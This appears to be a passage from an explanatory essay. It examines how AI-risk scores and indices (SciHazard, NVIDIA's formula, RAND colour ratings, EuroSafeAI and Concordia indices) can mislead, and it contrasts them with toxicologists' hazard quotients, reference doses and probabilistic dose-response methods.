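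*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how harmful AI models' answers to scientific questions are, provides some evidence that separate ratings help. Three doctoral researchers independently rated 173 samples. They gave each answer an overall rating for harm, and also rated how workable its instructions were and how much it added to what is publicly available. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the overall ratings reached 0.568, the two narrower ratings reached 0.811 and 0.768, and the combined score reached 0.832.

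The combined score is

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the danger of the question from 1 to 5, $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers, and $E$ and $N$ are the ratings for workability and novelty from 1 to 4. Part of its high agreement may be automatic, because a panel of AI models had already set $H$ for each question, so all three raters shared it. The agreement on $E$ and $N$ separately has no such help, and it is still far better than the agreement on overall harm. So breaking a vague judgement into parts does seem to make assessors more consistent. It wasn't cheap in this case, at about an hour and a half per sample before any cross-checking.

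Consistency doesn't show that the formula is sound, though. Multiplying by $R$ makes sense, because a refusal should cancel the score whatever codes the other factors use. Adding $E$ and $N$ is more doubtful. A complete recipe that anyone could find online ($E = 4$, $N = 1$) gets the same 5 as a novel idea that nobody could carry out ($E = 1$, $N = 4$). Li and colleagues had noticed that raters disagreed about how to weigh these two factors, and they settled the question by giving both equal weight. They also report that AI research agents averaged 32.3% higher than ordinary language models. That percentage would change if the most dangerous questions counted as 100 instead of 5.

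### NVIDIA's formula, step by step

NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64 resembles the risk priority number, with sums inside the product. Simkin and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

and assign these codes:

| Factor | Codes |
|---|---|
| Frequency | very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
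| Duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The score uses duration and speed of onset together to represent severity. Neither depends on how many people the hazard harms or how badly, so an instantaneous and permanent harm gets the top severity rating whether it affects one person or a million. For this reason alone, the score does not measure expected harm.

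#### Which values are possible

Each bracket adds two codes from 0.5, 1 and 2, so it can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. Multiplying one bracket by the other gives 18 different results, from 1 to 16. Multiplying these by a frequency of 1, 2, 3 or 4 gives 72 products, but many coincide, and 36 different values remain:

1, 1.5, 2, 2.25, 2.5, 3, 3.75, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 6.25, 6.75, 7.5, 8, 9, 10, 11.25, 12, 12.5, 13.5, 15, 16, 18, 18.75, 20, 22.5, 24, 25, 27, 30, 32, 36, 40, 48 and 64.

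No hazard can score between 48 and 64, because scoring above 48 requires the maximum in both brackets and the highest frequency, which gives 64.

The document's template for recording a risk analysis gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula can't produce. The score falls to 5 after three controls: a filter for toxic prompts, a limit on the rate of use, and a hidden watermark. These controls reduce frequency, speed of onset and difficulty of detection, but not duration or predictability. Even if each control worked as well as the codes allow, a starting score of 64 would fall only to $1 \times (2 + 0.5) \times (2 + 0.5) = 6.25$. From a starting score of 48, a score of 5 is possible for some hazards.

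The template is only an illustration, so the slip does no harm. The check takes a few minutes and would also work on a real assessment. An impossible score means that someone used another formula, adjusted the result by hand or made a mistake.

The possible scores also cluster at the low end. There are 324 ways to combine the ratings ($4 \times 3^4$), and 160 of them score 10 or less. Only 18 score above 32. A hazard that scores 32 has half the maximum score, but it scores higher than more than nine-tenths of the combinations. This is another reason not to read 32 as a 50% probability.

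#### A ranking that reverses

The frequency codes make "high probability" count four times as much as "very low probability" and twice as much as "low probability". In ordinary use, the gaps between such words are much larger. Suppose they mean 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% (invented figures), and compare two hazards:

| | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | low | high |
| Severity bracket | 4 | 2.5 |
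| Observability bracket | 4 | 2.5 |
| Score with NVIDIA's codes | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 6.25 = 25 |
| Score with probabilities | 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 6.25 = 3.125 |

Hazard X ranks higher than hazard Y with the published codes, but when probabilities replace the frequency codes, Y scores almost twenty times as much as X. The reversal hardly depends on the figures chosen. X stays ahead only if "high" is less than 2.56 times as likely as "low" (16 divided by 6.25), and few people would use the two words for probabilities that close.

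The two brackets have a similar weakness, because how they rank hazards depends on the numbers chosen as codes. A permanent hazard with a gradual onset gets $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, and an intermittent one with a rapid onset gets $1 + 1 = 2$. If the codes were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0.5, 1 and 2, both hazards would get 4.

#### What NVIDIA claims for the score

Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure, because people perceive risk differently, and they call relative levels across models and types of risk "far more valuable". This is a fair answer to the question of what 32 means on its own, but it doesn't address the reversal of X and Y, which is a change in their relative levels.

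Some comparisons between scores are reliable. If one hazard is at least as bad as another on all five ratings, it can't score lower under any coding that keeps the order of the levels. This usually applies when comparing a hazard before and after a control. A filter that makes a hazard less frequent and doesn't affect the other ratings will lower the score or leave it unchanged, whatever numbers the levels have. So an engineer can trust the direction of a change from 48 to 5, but can't conclude that nine-tenths of the risk has gone. Comparing disinformation with cyber attacks is much less reliable, because each is likely to be worse on some of the ratings.

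NVIDIA's preliminary screening avoids most of these problems by taking the maximum of its ratings. Assessors give a model a level from 1 to 5 for each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest becomes its overall level, so a favourable rating can't offset an unfavourable one. For example, machine translation is level 1 for capability and defence is level 4 for use, so a translation model for an army gets at least a 4. Someone still has to judge that level 4 for use is as serious as level 4 for autonomy, but the steps between levels don't have to be equal.

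### Colour ratings of biological tools

A colour rating avoids false precision because it carries less information than a number. The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 advanced AI tools for biology, such as tools that design proteins. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 got neither colour. Several of the red tools can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus escape the immune system.

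The colours are easy to use because each shows how much attention a tool needs. Amber means "look more closely", and would be hard to mistake for a percentage. But all 13 red tools are tied, so someone with time to examine only three of them can't use the colour to choose which.

Counting the colours turns them back into a percentage, which is easy to misread. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the government-backed report of the same name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. This figure probably comes from the red ratings, since 13 out of 57 is 22.8%. It is a share of tools and doesn't measure how often anyone misuses one. It also depends on which tools the assessors included and what they counted as misuse potential. Including amber tools would raise the share to 28 out of 57, or 49%. Adding 43 harmless tools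 to the assessment, for a total of 100, would lower the share of red tools to 13% without making any tool less dangerous.

RAND is developing an observatory that will keep such ratings up to date and assess each tool's accessibility as well as its capabilities and potential for misuse. Accessibility measures part of the exposure that a capability rating leaves out. The project also includes a calculator. Developers will enter a tool's characteristics and planned form of release, and receive a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate.

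Forecasters call probabilities "calibrated" when they match how often the events happen. If a hundred tools are each given a 10% chance of being misused, about ten should be misused. Nobody has a long enough record of biological attacks with such tools to make that comparison. A calculator could still be calibrated in a weaker sense, if its results agree with those RAND's experts would reach after a full review. That would be useful, particularly for small laboratories without security staff, but the output would still be an expert rating rather than a probability of harm.

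### Composite indices

A composite index combines several ratings into a single precise-looking number, most simply by averaging them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index of this type. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the index covers six tests for high-risk behaviour and that its leaderboards rank models by average score. If higher scores are worse, a model that scores 12 on all six tests averages 12, while a model that scores 60 on one test and 0 on the rest averages 10. The second model looks safer, although it is the only one with a serious problem.

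EuroSafeAI rated models on four dimensions derived from European law, with higher scores for better behaviour. On the leaderboard in its *Research Output*, the Chinese model GLM-5 scores 73, 96, 0 and 82, for an average of 63 and a grade of "Fair". If the dimension with the zero matters, "Fair" is a poor description of the model, and if it doesn't, it's unclear why it counts for a quarter of the average.

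#### What "rose 38%" can mean

Concordia AI found that its highest Risk Index for biological dangers rose 38% in a year. As with the 50% for loss of control, the percentage assumes a true zero. Even if the index has one, the figure could describe quite different events. Take an invented index that multiplies a model's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails:

$$\text{index} = \text{capability} \times \frac{100 - \text{safety}}{100}$$

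A model with capability 50 and safety 60 has an index of 20. If a new model has capability 69 and the same safety score, its index is 27.6, a rise of 38%. A new model with capability 50 and safety 44.8 also has an index of 27.6. The same rise can therefore come from a more capable model or a less guarded one, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each.

The 38% is also a rise in the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far, so a single model can cause it. Concordia found that over the same year the GPT and Claude families stayed at low levels, and some other families rose and then fell back. A cumulative maximum also can't go down, so the line on the chart would stay flat even if every developer made its next model safer.

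According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, the group launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026 and announced in August that risk indices had risen "severalfold". In May it had announced that safeguards against misuse were improving. Both announcements can be right, because an index can rise while safeguards improve. With the invented formula, a move from capability 20 and safety 60 to capability 80 and safety 70 triples the index, from 8 to 24. But version 2.0 may also have introduced new tests or a new formula. Before treating a severalfold rise as a change in the models, a reader should check whether Concordia rescored the older models on the new version.

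Concordia also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on any formula. It identifies the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. A model that is more capable and less safe than another ranks as more dangerous under any index that rises with capability and falls with safety. However, many pairs remain unranked because the more capable model is often also the safer one.

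Composite scores are also used to rate companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These percentages are shares of the available marks and don't measure a developer's chance of causing harm, although the researchers want developers to state the risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. They published all 780 individual scores with quotations and reasons, so a reader who thinks the weights are wrong can choose others and recalculate the totals.

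### How a chosen weight changes a grade

EuroSafeAI's newer dashboard lets readers do this on screen. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public tests. They grouped the results under the four kinds of danger in the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and one of fifteen grades from F− to A+. The published grades fit equal bands of about 6.7 points.

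A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{\,1-w} \times (100 - c)^{w}$$

Here $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is the model's score on an outside index of general ability, and $w$ is the weight on the slider. The result depends only on safety at $w = 0$ and only on lack of capability at $w = 1$. Suppose model A is well behaved and capable, with $s = 75$ and $c = 55$, and model B is badly behaved and weak, with $s = 50$ and $c = 10$. Both models are invented.

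| Weight $w$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 (B+) | 50.0 (C) |
| 0.25 | 66.0 (B−) | 57.9 (C+) |
| 0.5 | 58.1 (C+) | 67.1 (B) |
| 0.75 | 51.1 (C) | 77.7 (B+) |
| 1 | 45.0 (C−) | 90.0 (A) |

The models swap ranks at a weight of about 0.37. A reader can't determine from test results whether to set the slider above or below that point. The choice depends on whether the reader worries more about a capable model that usually refuses or a weak one that usually complies, which depends on who will use the models and for what.

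Using the geometric mean is also a choice that affects the score. A model that agrees to every harmful request but has no ability at all ($s = 0$, $c = 0$) scores 0, the worst possible grade, at any weight below 1. A model that refuses every harmful request but has the highest capability rating ($s = 100$, $c = 100$) also scores 0 at any weight above zero. The invented index in the Concordia example rates both as harmless, because a model must be both capable and willing to count as dangerous. That seems closer to how harm happens through misuse. For loss of control, though, a very capable model that passed every safety test might still deserve some suspicion.

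The dashboard's other switch changes how it combines answers to the same question. The researchers ask each question in several rewordings and in a simulated work setting. The average view counts all the answers, while the worst-case view keeps only the least safe answer to each question and then averages across questions. All 18 models score lower in the worst-case view, by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B score almost the same in the average view, at 72.42 and 72.35, but fall to 35.8 and 50.3 in the worst-case view. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it works, so the worst-case score is the better guide to misuse. However, it still averages across questions, so one disastrous answer among more than a thousand would barely change it.

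Less visible weights can also affect rankings. The overall scores for companies match a plain average of the four dangers, so manipulation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction. This gives xAI 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai 59.3. If loss of control counted double, xAI would score 59.7 and Z.ai 60.4, which would reverse their order and raise Z.ai from C+ to B−. Averaging within a single danger can hide even more. Google's B− for weapons, at 60.9, is the average of 97.2 on a test with direct requests for help with an attack and 24.6 on a test with requests for specific technical help.

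Emmerson and colleagues built the controls to expose choices like these, and the controls seem to help. In their survey of 21 volunteers, 15 agreed that the dashboard encouraged them to check how other reasonable settings would change the ranking. This is modest support for the view that scores can improve a discussion, because it rests on a few people's self-reports. Only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

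## How toxicologists read hazard quotients and turn them into probabilities

The hazard quotient compares a person's exposure to a substance with a dose that carries no appreciable risk. It avoids most of the faults of multiplied ratings because nobody has to invent codes for it, but it isn't a probability of harm. Over some thirty years, toxicologists have worked out what they would have to add to turn it into one, and scores for AI models also lack much of what they add.

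### From an animal study to a reference dose

Toxicologists usually start with a study in which groups of animals receive different daily doses of a substance, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg-day). They look for the highest dose at which the animals show no more harm than untreated animals. Suppose this dose, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), is 10 mg/kg-day.

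The no-effect dose depends partly on the size of the study. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a group of 10 animals has a 35% chance of showing no harm, while a group of 50 has a 0.5% chance. Small studies therefore tend to miss weak effects and give higher no-effect doses, which makes the substance look safer.

A benchmark dose avoids this. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results at all doses, find the dose that produces a chosen amount of effect, such as harm in 10% of the animals, and use the lower end of its confidence interval. A small study gives a wider interval, and therefore a lower, more cautious dose. According to the National Academies' *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014), assessors prefer this method because it uses more of the data, but they use a no-effect dose when there are too few data to fit a curve.

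They then divide by uncertainty factors. One factor, usually 10, allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 allows for some people being more sensitive than others. Assessors may add further factors of 3 or 10 if the study was short, if even its lowest dose did harm, or if important studies are missing. The result is the reference dose:

$$\text{reference dose} = \frac{10}{10 \times 10} = 0.1 \text{ mg/kg-day}$$

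The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a reference dose in *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* as a daily dose "likely to be without an appreciable risk of deleterious effects" over a lifetime, even for sensitive groups. The equivalent for substances in the air is a reference concentration.

If someone takes in 0.3 mg/kg-day, the hazard quotient is

$$\text{hazard quotient} = \frac{\text{exposure}}{\text{reference dose}} = \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3$$

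EPA's *Hazard Quotient*, a table for assessing pollution from waste incinerators, lists the quotient as "unitless" and adjusts it for time away from home. If daily exposure would give someone a quotient of 3, exposure on 350 days a year gives about 2.9.

### What a quotient permits

EPA considers exposures with a hazard quotient of 1 or less unlikely to cause harm. Above 1, the potential for harm increases with exposure. The agency adds that the quotient "should not be interpreted as a probability of adverse effects".

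In practice, toxicologists use the quotient to decide whether to investigate further. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which assesses health risks at polluted sites in the US, gives an example in its *Calculating Hazard Quotients and Cancer Risk Estimates*. A family's drinking water contains the industrial chemical 1,2,3-trichloropropane. A baby with a high intake would take in 0.50 mg/kg-day of the chemical. The guideline is 0.005 mg/kg-day, so the quotient is 100. Older teenagers with a typical intake would have a quotient of 7.5. ATSDR calls for the same in-depth analysis of the chemical's effects in both cases. A quotient below 1 would have meant that effects other than cancer "should not be an issue".

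Because exposure is on a ratio scale, a quotient of 6 means twice the exposure of a quotient of 3, but it doesn't mean twice the risk. ATSDR points out that its guidelines aren't thresholds of toxicity, so harm doesn't begin at exactly 1. EPA puts the uncertainty in a reference dose at "perhaps an order of magnitude". If that range is centred on 0.1, the reference dose could be from about 0.03 to 0.3, and the quotient of 3 could be from about 1 to 9.

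The quotient also rises when the assessors know less. If the animal study lasted only three months and the assessors added a factor of 10 to account for that, the reference dose would fall to 0.01 and the quotient would rise from 3 to 30. A longer study might bring the quotient back to 3 without any change in the water or the people who drink it.

### Adding quotients into a hazard index

People are usually exposed to several substances at once. A hazard index adds up the quotients:

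$$\text{hazard index} = \frac{E_1}{R_1} + \frac{E_2}{R_2} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{R_n}$$

where $E$ is the exposure to each substance and $R$ is its reference dose. The sum can exceed 1 even when every quotient is below 1. Two solvents with quotients of 0.6 and 0.5 give an index of 1.1, so together they call for a closer look although neither does alone.

Adding the quotients assumes that one substance acts like a stronger or weaker version of the other, so that 0.6 of one reference dose and 0.5 of another act like 1.1 reference doses of a single substance. Under EPA's 1989 guidance for polluted sites, addition is most appropriate for substances that cause the same effect in the same way, and assessors can separate substances by effect and mechanism if the total for all of them exceeds 1. For example, if both solvents damage the liver and a third substance with a quotient of 0.4 damages only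 the kidneys, separate indexes of 1.1 for the liver and 0.4 for the kidneys are more informative than the total of 1.5.

The exposures must also reach the same people over comparable periods, so an assessor shouldn't add a quotient for one day's exposure to one for a lifetime's. If one substance makes another more toxic, for instance by stopping the body from breaking it down, the index will be too low.

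Even a properly calculated index isn't a probability. The 1989 guidance says concern doesn't rise linearly as exposure passes the reference dose, because reference doses differ in precision and in the severity of the effects they protect against.

### Two substances with the same quotient

Turning an exposure into a probability requires knowing what share of people it would affect. A person's tolerance is the lowest dose that would cause the effect in them. Toxicologists often assume that tolerances follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median and the geometric standard deviation define this distribution. The median is the dose that would affect half the population, and the geometric standard deviation measures the spread. If the geometric standard deviation is 2, about two-thirds of people have a tolerance between half the median and twice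 the median.

The share of people affected at dose $d$ is then

$$\text{share affected} = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln d - \ln m}{\ln s}\right)$$

where $m$ is the median, $s$ is the geometric standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets.

Two invented substances, A and B, both had a no-effect dose of 10 mg/kg-day in rats, so both have a reference dose of 0.1. The median tolerance in people is 10 for A, with a geometric standard deviation of 2, and 1 for B, with a geometric standard deviation of 3. At an exposure of 0.3, the value in brackets is −5.06 for A and −1.10 for B.

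| Exposure (mg/kg-day) | Quotient for both | People affected by A | People affected by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about 15 in a trillion | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 3 | about 2 in 10 million | 14% |
| 3 | 30 | 4% | 84% |

At a quotient of 3, in a city of a million people, substance A would probably affect nobody, and substance B would affect about 137,000. Each person is about 650,000 times as likely to be affected by B as by A. Even at a quotient of 1, where EPA would call harm unlikely, B affects more than one person in a hundred.

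The difference arises because the factors of 10 are the same for both substances, even though people respond to the two differently. People tolerate A about as well as the rats did, and they don't differ much from one another, so most of the hundredfold margin is spare. People are ten times as sensitive to B as the rats were, which uses up one factor of 10, and their tolerances vary so widely that the other isn't quite enough. An assessor can't tell from the quotient which kind of substance it describes.

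This matters most when reducing the exposure is expensive. A city that could afford to remove only one of the substances from its water should choose B, but the quotients alone give no reason to prefer either one.

### Slope factors and the RSEI score

For most substances that cause cancer, EPA does calculate a probability. It assumes that any dose carries some risk and that the risk is proportional to the dose. The slope factor is the added lifetime probability of cancer for each mg/kg-day of exposure. EPA normally takes it from the upper end of a confidence range, so the calculated probability is an upper bound and the true risk may be much lower.

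ATSDR multiplies the dose by the slope factor and by the fraction of a 78-year life for which the exposure lasts. In one of its examples, an adult accidentally swallows traces of soil containing the pesticide dieldrin over 30 years. The dose is 0.0000043 mg/kg-day and the slope factor is 16, so

$$\text{added cancer risk} = 0.0000043 \times 16 \times \frac{30}{78} \approx 0.000026$$

or about 26 in a million. Unlike a quotient, this figure specifies an event, a period and an exposure. It also fits a common scale for decisions. Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023), in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, report that EPA typically treats one added cancer in a million people as negligible and accepts up to one in 10,000 from all the carcinogens at a waste site together.

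Toxicologists calculate the probability from the straight line instead of counting cases, because an experiment that could detect a risk of one in a million would need millions of animals. At high doses, the line can give probabilities above 1. A lifetime dose of 0.1 mg/kg-day of dieldrin would give 1.6, so EPA's guidance uses a formula that levels off below 1 when the risk is large.

EPA's Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model ranks the toxic chemicals that factories release. Its score multiplies a weight for the chemical's toxicity, an estimated dose and the number of people who receive it. EPA describes the score as unitless and meant for comparison with other RSEI scores, so it is no closer to a probability than the hazard quotient, even though it includes the number of people exposed.

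Suppose two factories release a chemical with a toxicity weight of 10. The first gives half a million people a dose of 0.001, and the second gives a thousand people a dose of 0.1. The scores are 5,000 and 1,000. The first factory ranks higher even though each neighbour of the second gets a hundred times the dose. That ranking may suit an inspector who wants to reduce total exposure, but it would mislead someone deciding where to live. Neither score estimates how many people will fall ill. EPA derives the toxicity weights from slope factors and reference values, so the scores put cancer and other effects on one scale without giving the probability of either.

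### Replacing the factors of 10 with distributions

Several researchers proposed probabilistic versions of the reference dose in the 1990s and early 2000s. Chiu recalls in *Introduction to Probabilistic Methods in Risk Assessment* (2024) that none of these proposals "caught on" with regulators and that many people saw them as a "solution in search of a problem".

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), which an expert committee wrote at EPA's request, recommended redefining the reference dose as a "risk-specific dose". This dose would come with the percentage of the population above or below an acceptable level of risk, and with a degree of confidence in that percentage. The committee wanted this partly so that regulators could compare the benefits of a cleanup with its costs, which they can't do if they know only that exposure is three times the reference dose.

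The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme (WHO/IPCS) published a method in 2014. Chiu and Slob (2015) set out the theory behind it in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. The method keeps the familiar steps from an animal dose to a human one, but replaces each single number with a distribution of plausible values.

They also separate variability, the real differences between people, from uncertainty, the assessor's lack of knowledge. Research can reduce only the uncertainty. The traditional factors mix the two. For example, the factor of 10 for sensitive people accounts for both, because people differ and nobody knows exactly how much they differ for a given chemical.

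Chiu and Slob work through an example in which a chemical changes the body weight of rats. They first choose how large an effect to protect against, in this case a 5% change. Then they estimate the dose that produces it in three steps:

| Dose that causes a 5% change in weight | 90% range (mg/kg-day) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| In the rats | 5.6 to 11 | 2 |
| In a typical person | 0.53 to 5.5 | 10 |
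| In a person more sensitive than 99% of people | 0.031 to 1.4 | 45 |

Toxicologists first fit curves to the rat data and repeat the fit on resampled data to see how much the result varies.

In the second, they adjust for body size, because larger animals generally need less of a substance per kilogram to show the same effect. Going from a rat of about half a kilogram to a person of 70 kg, the adjustment divides the dose per kilogram by about 4.4. They then allow for people being unusually sensitive or insensitive to this particular chemical. They expect no further difference between species on average, but they use a distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 2, a figure taken from past comparisons between species.

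The third step uses data on how much people have varied in their responses to other chemicals. Chiu and Slob assume that people's tolerances follow a lognormal distribution and calculate the dose that would affect the most sensitive 1% of the population.

A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the human dose, and repeats this ten million times. The lower end of the final range, 0.031 mg/kg-day, can serve as a probabilistic reference dose. The assessors are 95% confident that at this dose no more than 1% of people would have a weight change of 5% or more. The traditional definition of a reference dose does not specify an effect size, a share of the population or a confidence level.

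The same calculation can start from an exposure and give a range for the share of people affected. That share is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the population is harmed. A regulator who needs one number has to average over the uncertainty. If a substance were equally likely to behave like A or like B, the probability of harm at a dose of 0.3 would be about 7%, even though neither substance affects 7% of people.

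### How cautious the factors of 10 turn out to be

Multiplying several cautious factors can be more cautious than it looks. Suppose two independent lognormal factors each have a median of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10. Multiplying the two cautious values of 10 gives 100, but the product of the factors has a 5% chance of exceeding about 26, because both factors are unlikely to be extreme at once.

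But the factors also have to cover differences that assessors should expect, which can use up the margin. In the rat example, the traditional method divides the lower benchmark dose of 5.6 by 100 to get 0.056, almost twice the probabilistic reference dose. Body size accounts for a factor of about 4.4. For a typical chemical, the difference between a typical person and one of the most sensitive 1% accounts for a factor of about 5.7. Multiplied together, these come to about 25, so a factor of 100 leaves only a factor of about 4 for everything the assessors don't know.

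*Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment* (Chiu, 2020) uses historical data to estimate how often the factor of 10 for human variability is large enough. It is enough for about 90% of chemicals if "sensitive" means the most sensitive 5% of people, but for only about 70% if it means the most sensitive 1%. Substances A and B look fairly ordinary against the same data. The median chemical in the framework has a geometric standard deviation of about 2.1, close to A's, and about one chemical in five has a deviation above B's 3.

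Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the RfD*, applied the method to 1,464 reference doses for 608 chemicals. Most of the traditional values were within a factor of ten of the probabilistic ones for 1% of the population. At the traditional reference dose, however, the upper 95% bound on the share of people affected was often several percent. Nielsen and colleagues give a lower typical range for this work, from one in 1,000 to one in 100, with extremes from below one in 10,000 to 62%.

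These are upper bounds, so the true shares are probably smaller. The effects also range from a shift in a blood test to death, so a 2% chance may be acceptable for some effects but not for others. Still, two people exposed to different chemicals, each at a hazard quotient of exactly 1, can have very different upper bounds on their risk.

### A probability for a dry-cleaning solvent

Nielsen and colleagues did the conversion for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, using a 1995 study of 65 dry-cleaning workers in Detroit. Workers with medium exposure, at 23.2 parts per million (ppm) in the air, scored 6% lower on a test of visual memory than workers with low exposure, at 11.2 ppm. Those with high exposure, at 40.8 ppm, scored 14% lower. The study had no unexposed group, so the researchers used the 12 ppm difference between the medium and low groups. They then adjusted it from working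 hours to continuous exposure, which reduced it to 4.3 ppm.

Because the data came from people, they needed no factor for species. They did need to get from a dose that caused harm to one that causes a 5% drop in memory score, and then to a sensitive person. Their first calculation for the most sensitive 1% used typical values from the WHO method:

$$\frac{4.3}{10 \times 0.33 \times 9.7} \approx 0.13 \text{ ppm}$$

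The 10 converts a harmful dose to a no-effect dose, the 0.33 converts that to a benchmark dose, and the 9.7 allows for differences between people. (It is higher than the 5.7 above because this simplified version of the method matches the ends of a lopsided distribution and not its middle.)

Each of these values is uncertain, and Nielsen and colleagues combined the uncertainties into a single factor of about 11. Dividing 0.13 ppm by 11 gives about 0.01 ppm, the concentration at which the researchers are 95% confident that no more than one person in 100 would lose 5% of their score. The corresponding concentration for one person in 1,000 is 0.004 ppm. EPA's reference concentration for the solvent, 0.0059 ppm, lies between the two.

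They then estimated directly that 3.6 ppm would cause a 5% drop in the workers' scores, which was possible because the scores fell in roughly a straight line as exposure rose. This method avoided two uncertain conversions and raised the concentration corresponding to a risk of one in 1,000 to 0.02 ppm. Across both methods, their 95% upper confidence bound on the risk at EPA's reference concentration was between 0.3 and 1.5 in 1,000.

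The workers and the test were the same, so the fivefold difference between the two ends of the range comes from the choice of method alone. A probability can therefore have a precise definition and still be a rough estimate.

The calculation also lets a regulator compare the memory effect with cancer, which wouldn't be possible with only a quotient for one and a probability for the other. EPA estimates that the same concentration adds a cancer risk of about one in 100,000, so the risk of the memory effect is roughly a hundred times higher. Nielsen and colleagues caution that severity matters too, and a slightly worse memory score is not as bad as cancer.

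### The dispute over a single method

The most disputed part of *Science and Decisions* was its proposal to treat cancer and other effects in the same way. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that the body can repair or compensate for the damage from small doses of most poisons, so each person has a threshold below which a dose does no harm. Supporters of a single method reply that thresholds differ between people, and that other chemicals, ageing and disease have already brought some people close to theirs, so a small extra dose may harm them. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a population's response to low doses rises in a straight line with dose, as EPA assumes for cancer.

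Lorenz Rhomberg and colleagues objected in a 2011 paper, *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception, not the rule*. The formula for substances A and B supports them on one point, that different thresholds alone don't produce a straight-line response, at least when tolerances are lognormal. If the response were a straight line, cutting the dose from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the number of people affected by a factor of 3. Under the formula, the number falls by a factor of about 8 for B and about 14,000 for A.

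Background exposure can produce a straight line at low doses. Suppose everyone already carries a burden equivalent to 0.3 mg/kg-day of substance B. An extra 0.01 mg/kg-day would then affect about another 0.7% of people, and an extra 0.001 about 0.07%, so the added risk is almost exactly proportional to the added dose. Without the background, a dose of 0.01 would affect only about one person in 70,000. The risk at low doses therefore depends a good deal on how often a chemical adds to harm that is already under way. Nielsen and colleagues cite lead and airborne particles, for which the human data show a straight line or a steeper one at low exposures. That is strong evidence for those two pollutants, but both are unusually common and well studied, so they may not be typical.

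Chiu and Slob's method doesn't require agreement on whether each person has a threshold dose for tumours. They calculated the results under two assumptions. In the first, each person gets a tumour once the dose passes their threshold. In the second, a dose gives each person some chance of a tumour. For one added case in 10,000 people, the lower bound on the dose was about seven times higher under the first assumption than under the second. But the 90% range of each estimate spanned a factor of about 200, so in this example the choice of assumption mattered less than the other uncertainties.

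The straight line gave a dose of 0.00022 mg/kg-day, which is slightly less cautious than the lottery's lower bound of 0.00018. So even a slope factor, which is supposed to give an upper bound, doesn't always reach 95% confidence once the assessor includes the uncertainty about how species and people differ.

Other objections concern the data. The distributions for human variability come mainly from drug trials in small groups of healthy adults, so they probably understate how much children, older people and the sick differ. Assessors also usually start from the study that found harm at the lowest dose, and nobody has a good way to express that choice as a distribution. Chiu and Slob concede much of this but point out that the traditional method has the same gaps, which are harder to see behind its conventional factor of 10. This seems right, although people are more likely to trust a range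 with a stated confidence level than a round number, so those who set the distributions have to make sure that trust is justified.

Regulators have been slow to change. EPA held a workshop on probabilistic methods in 2024, and some of its scientists have tried the approach on acrolein, an irritant in smoke. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a 2023 consensus statement, recommended replacing traditional reference doses. But according to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026), EPA "has yet to codify a probabilistic approach". For HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, that paper calculated a traditional reference dose of 0.001 mg/kg-day and a probabilistic one of 0.0005. When the two are that close, a regulator who only wants a safe limit has little reason to do the extra work of a probabilistic calculation.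 The case for doing it is much stronger when exposure is already above the limit and someone has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

### What a capability threshold has and lacks

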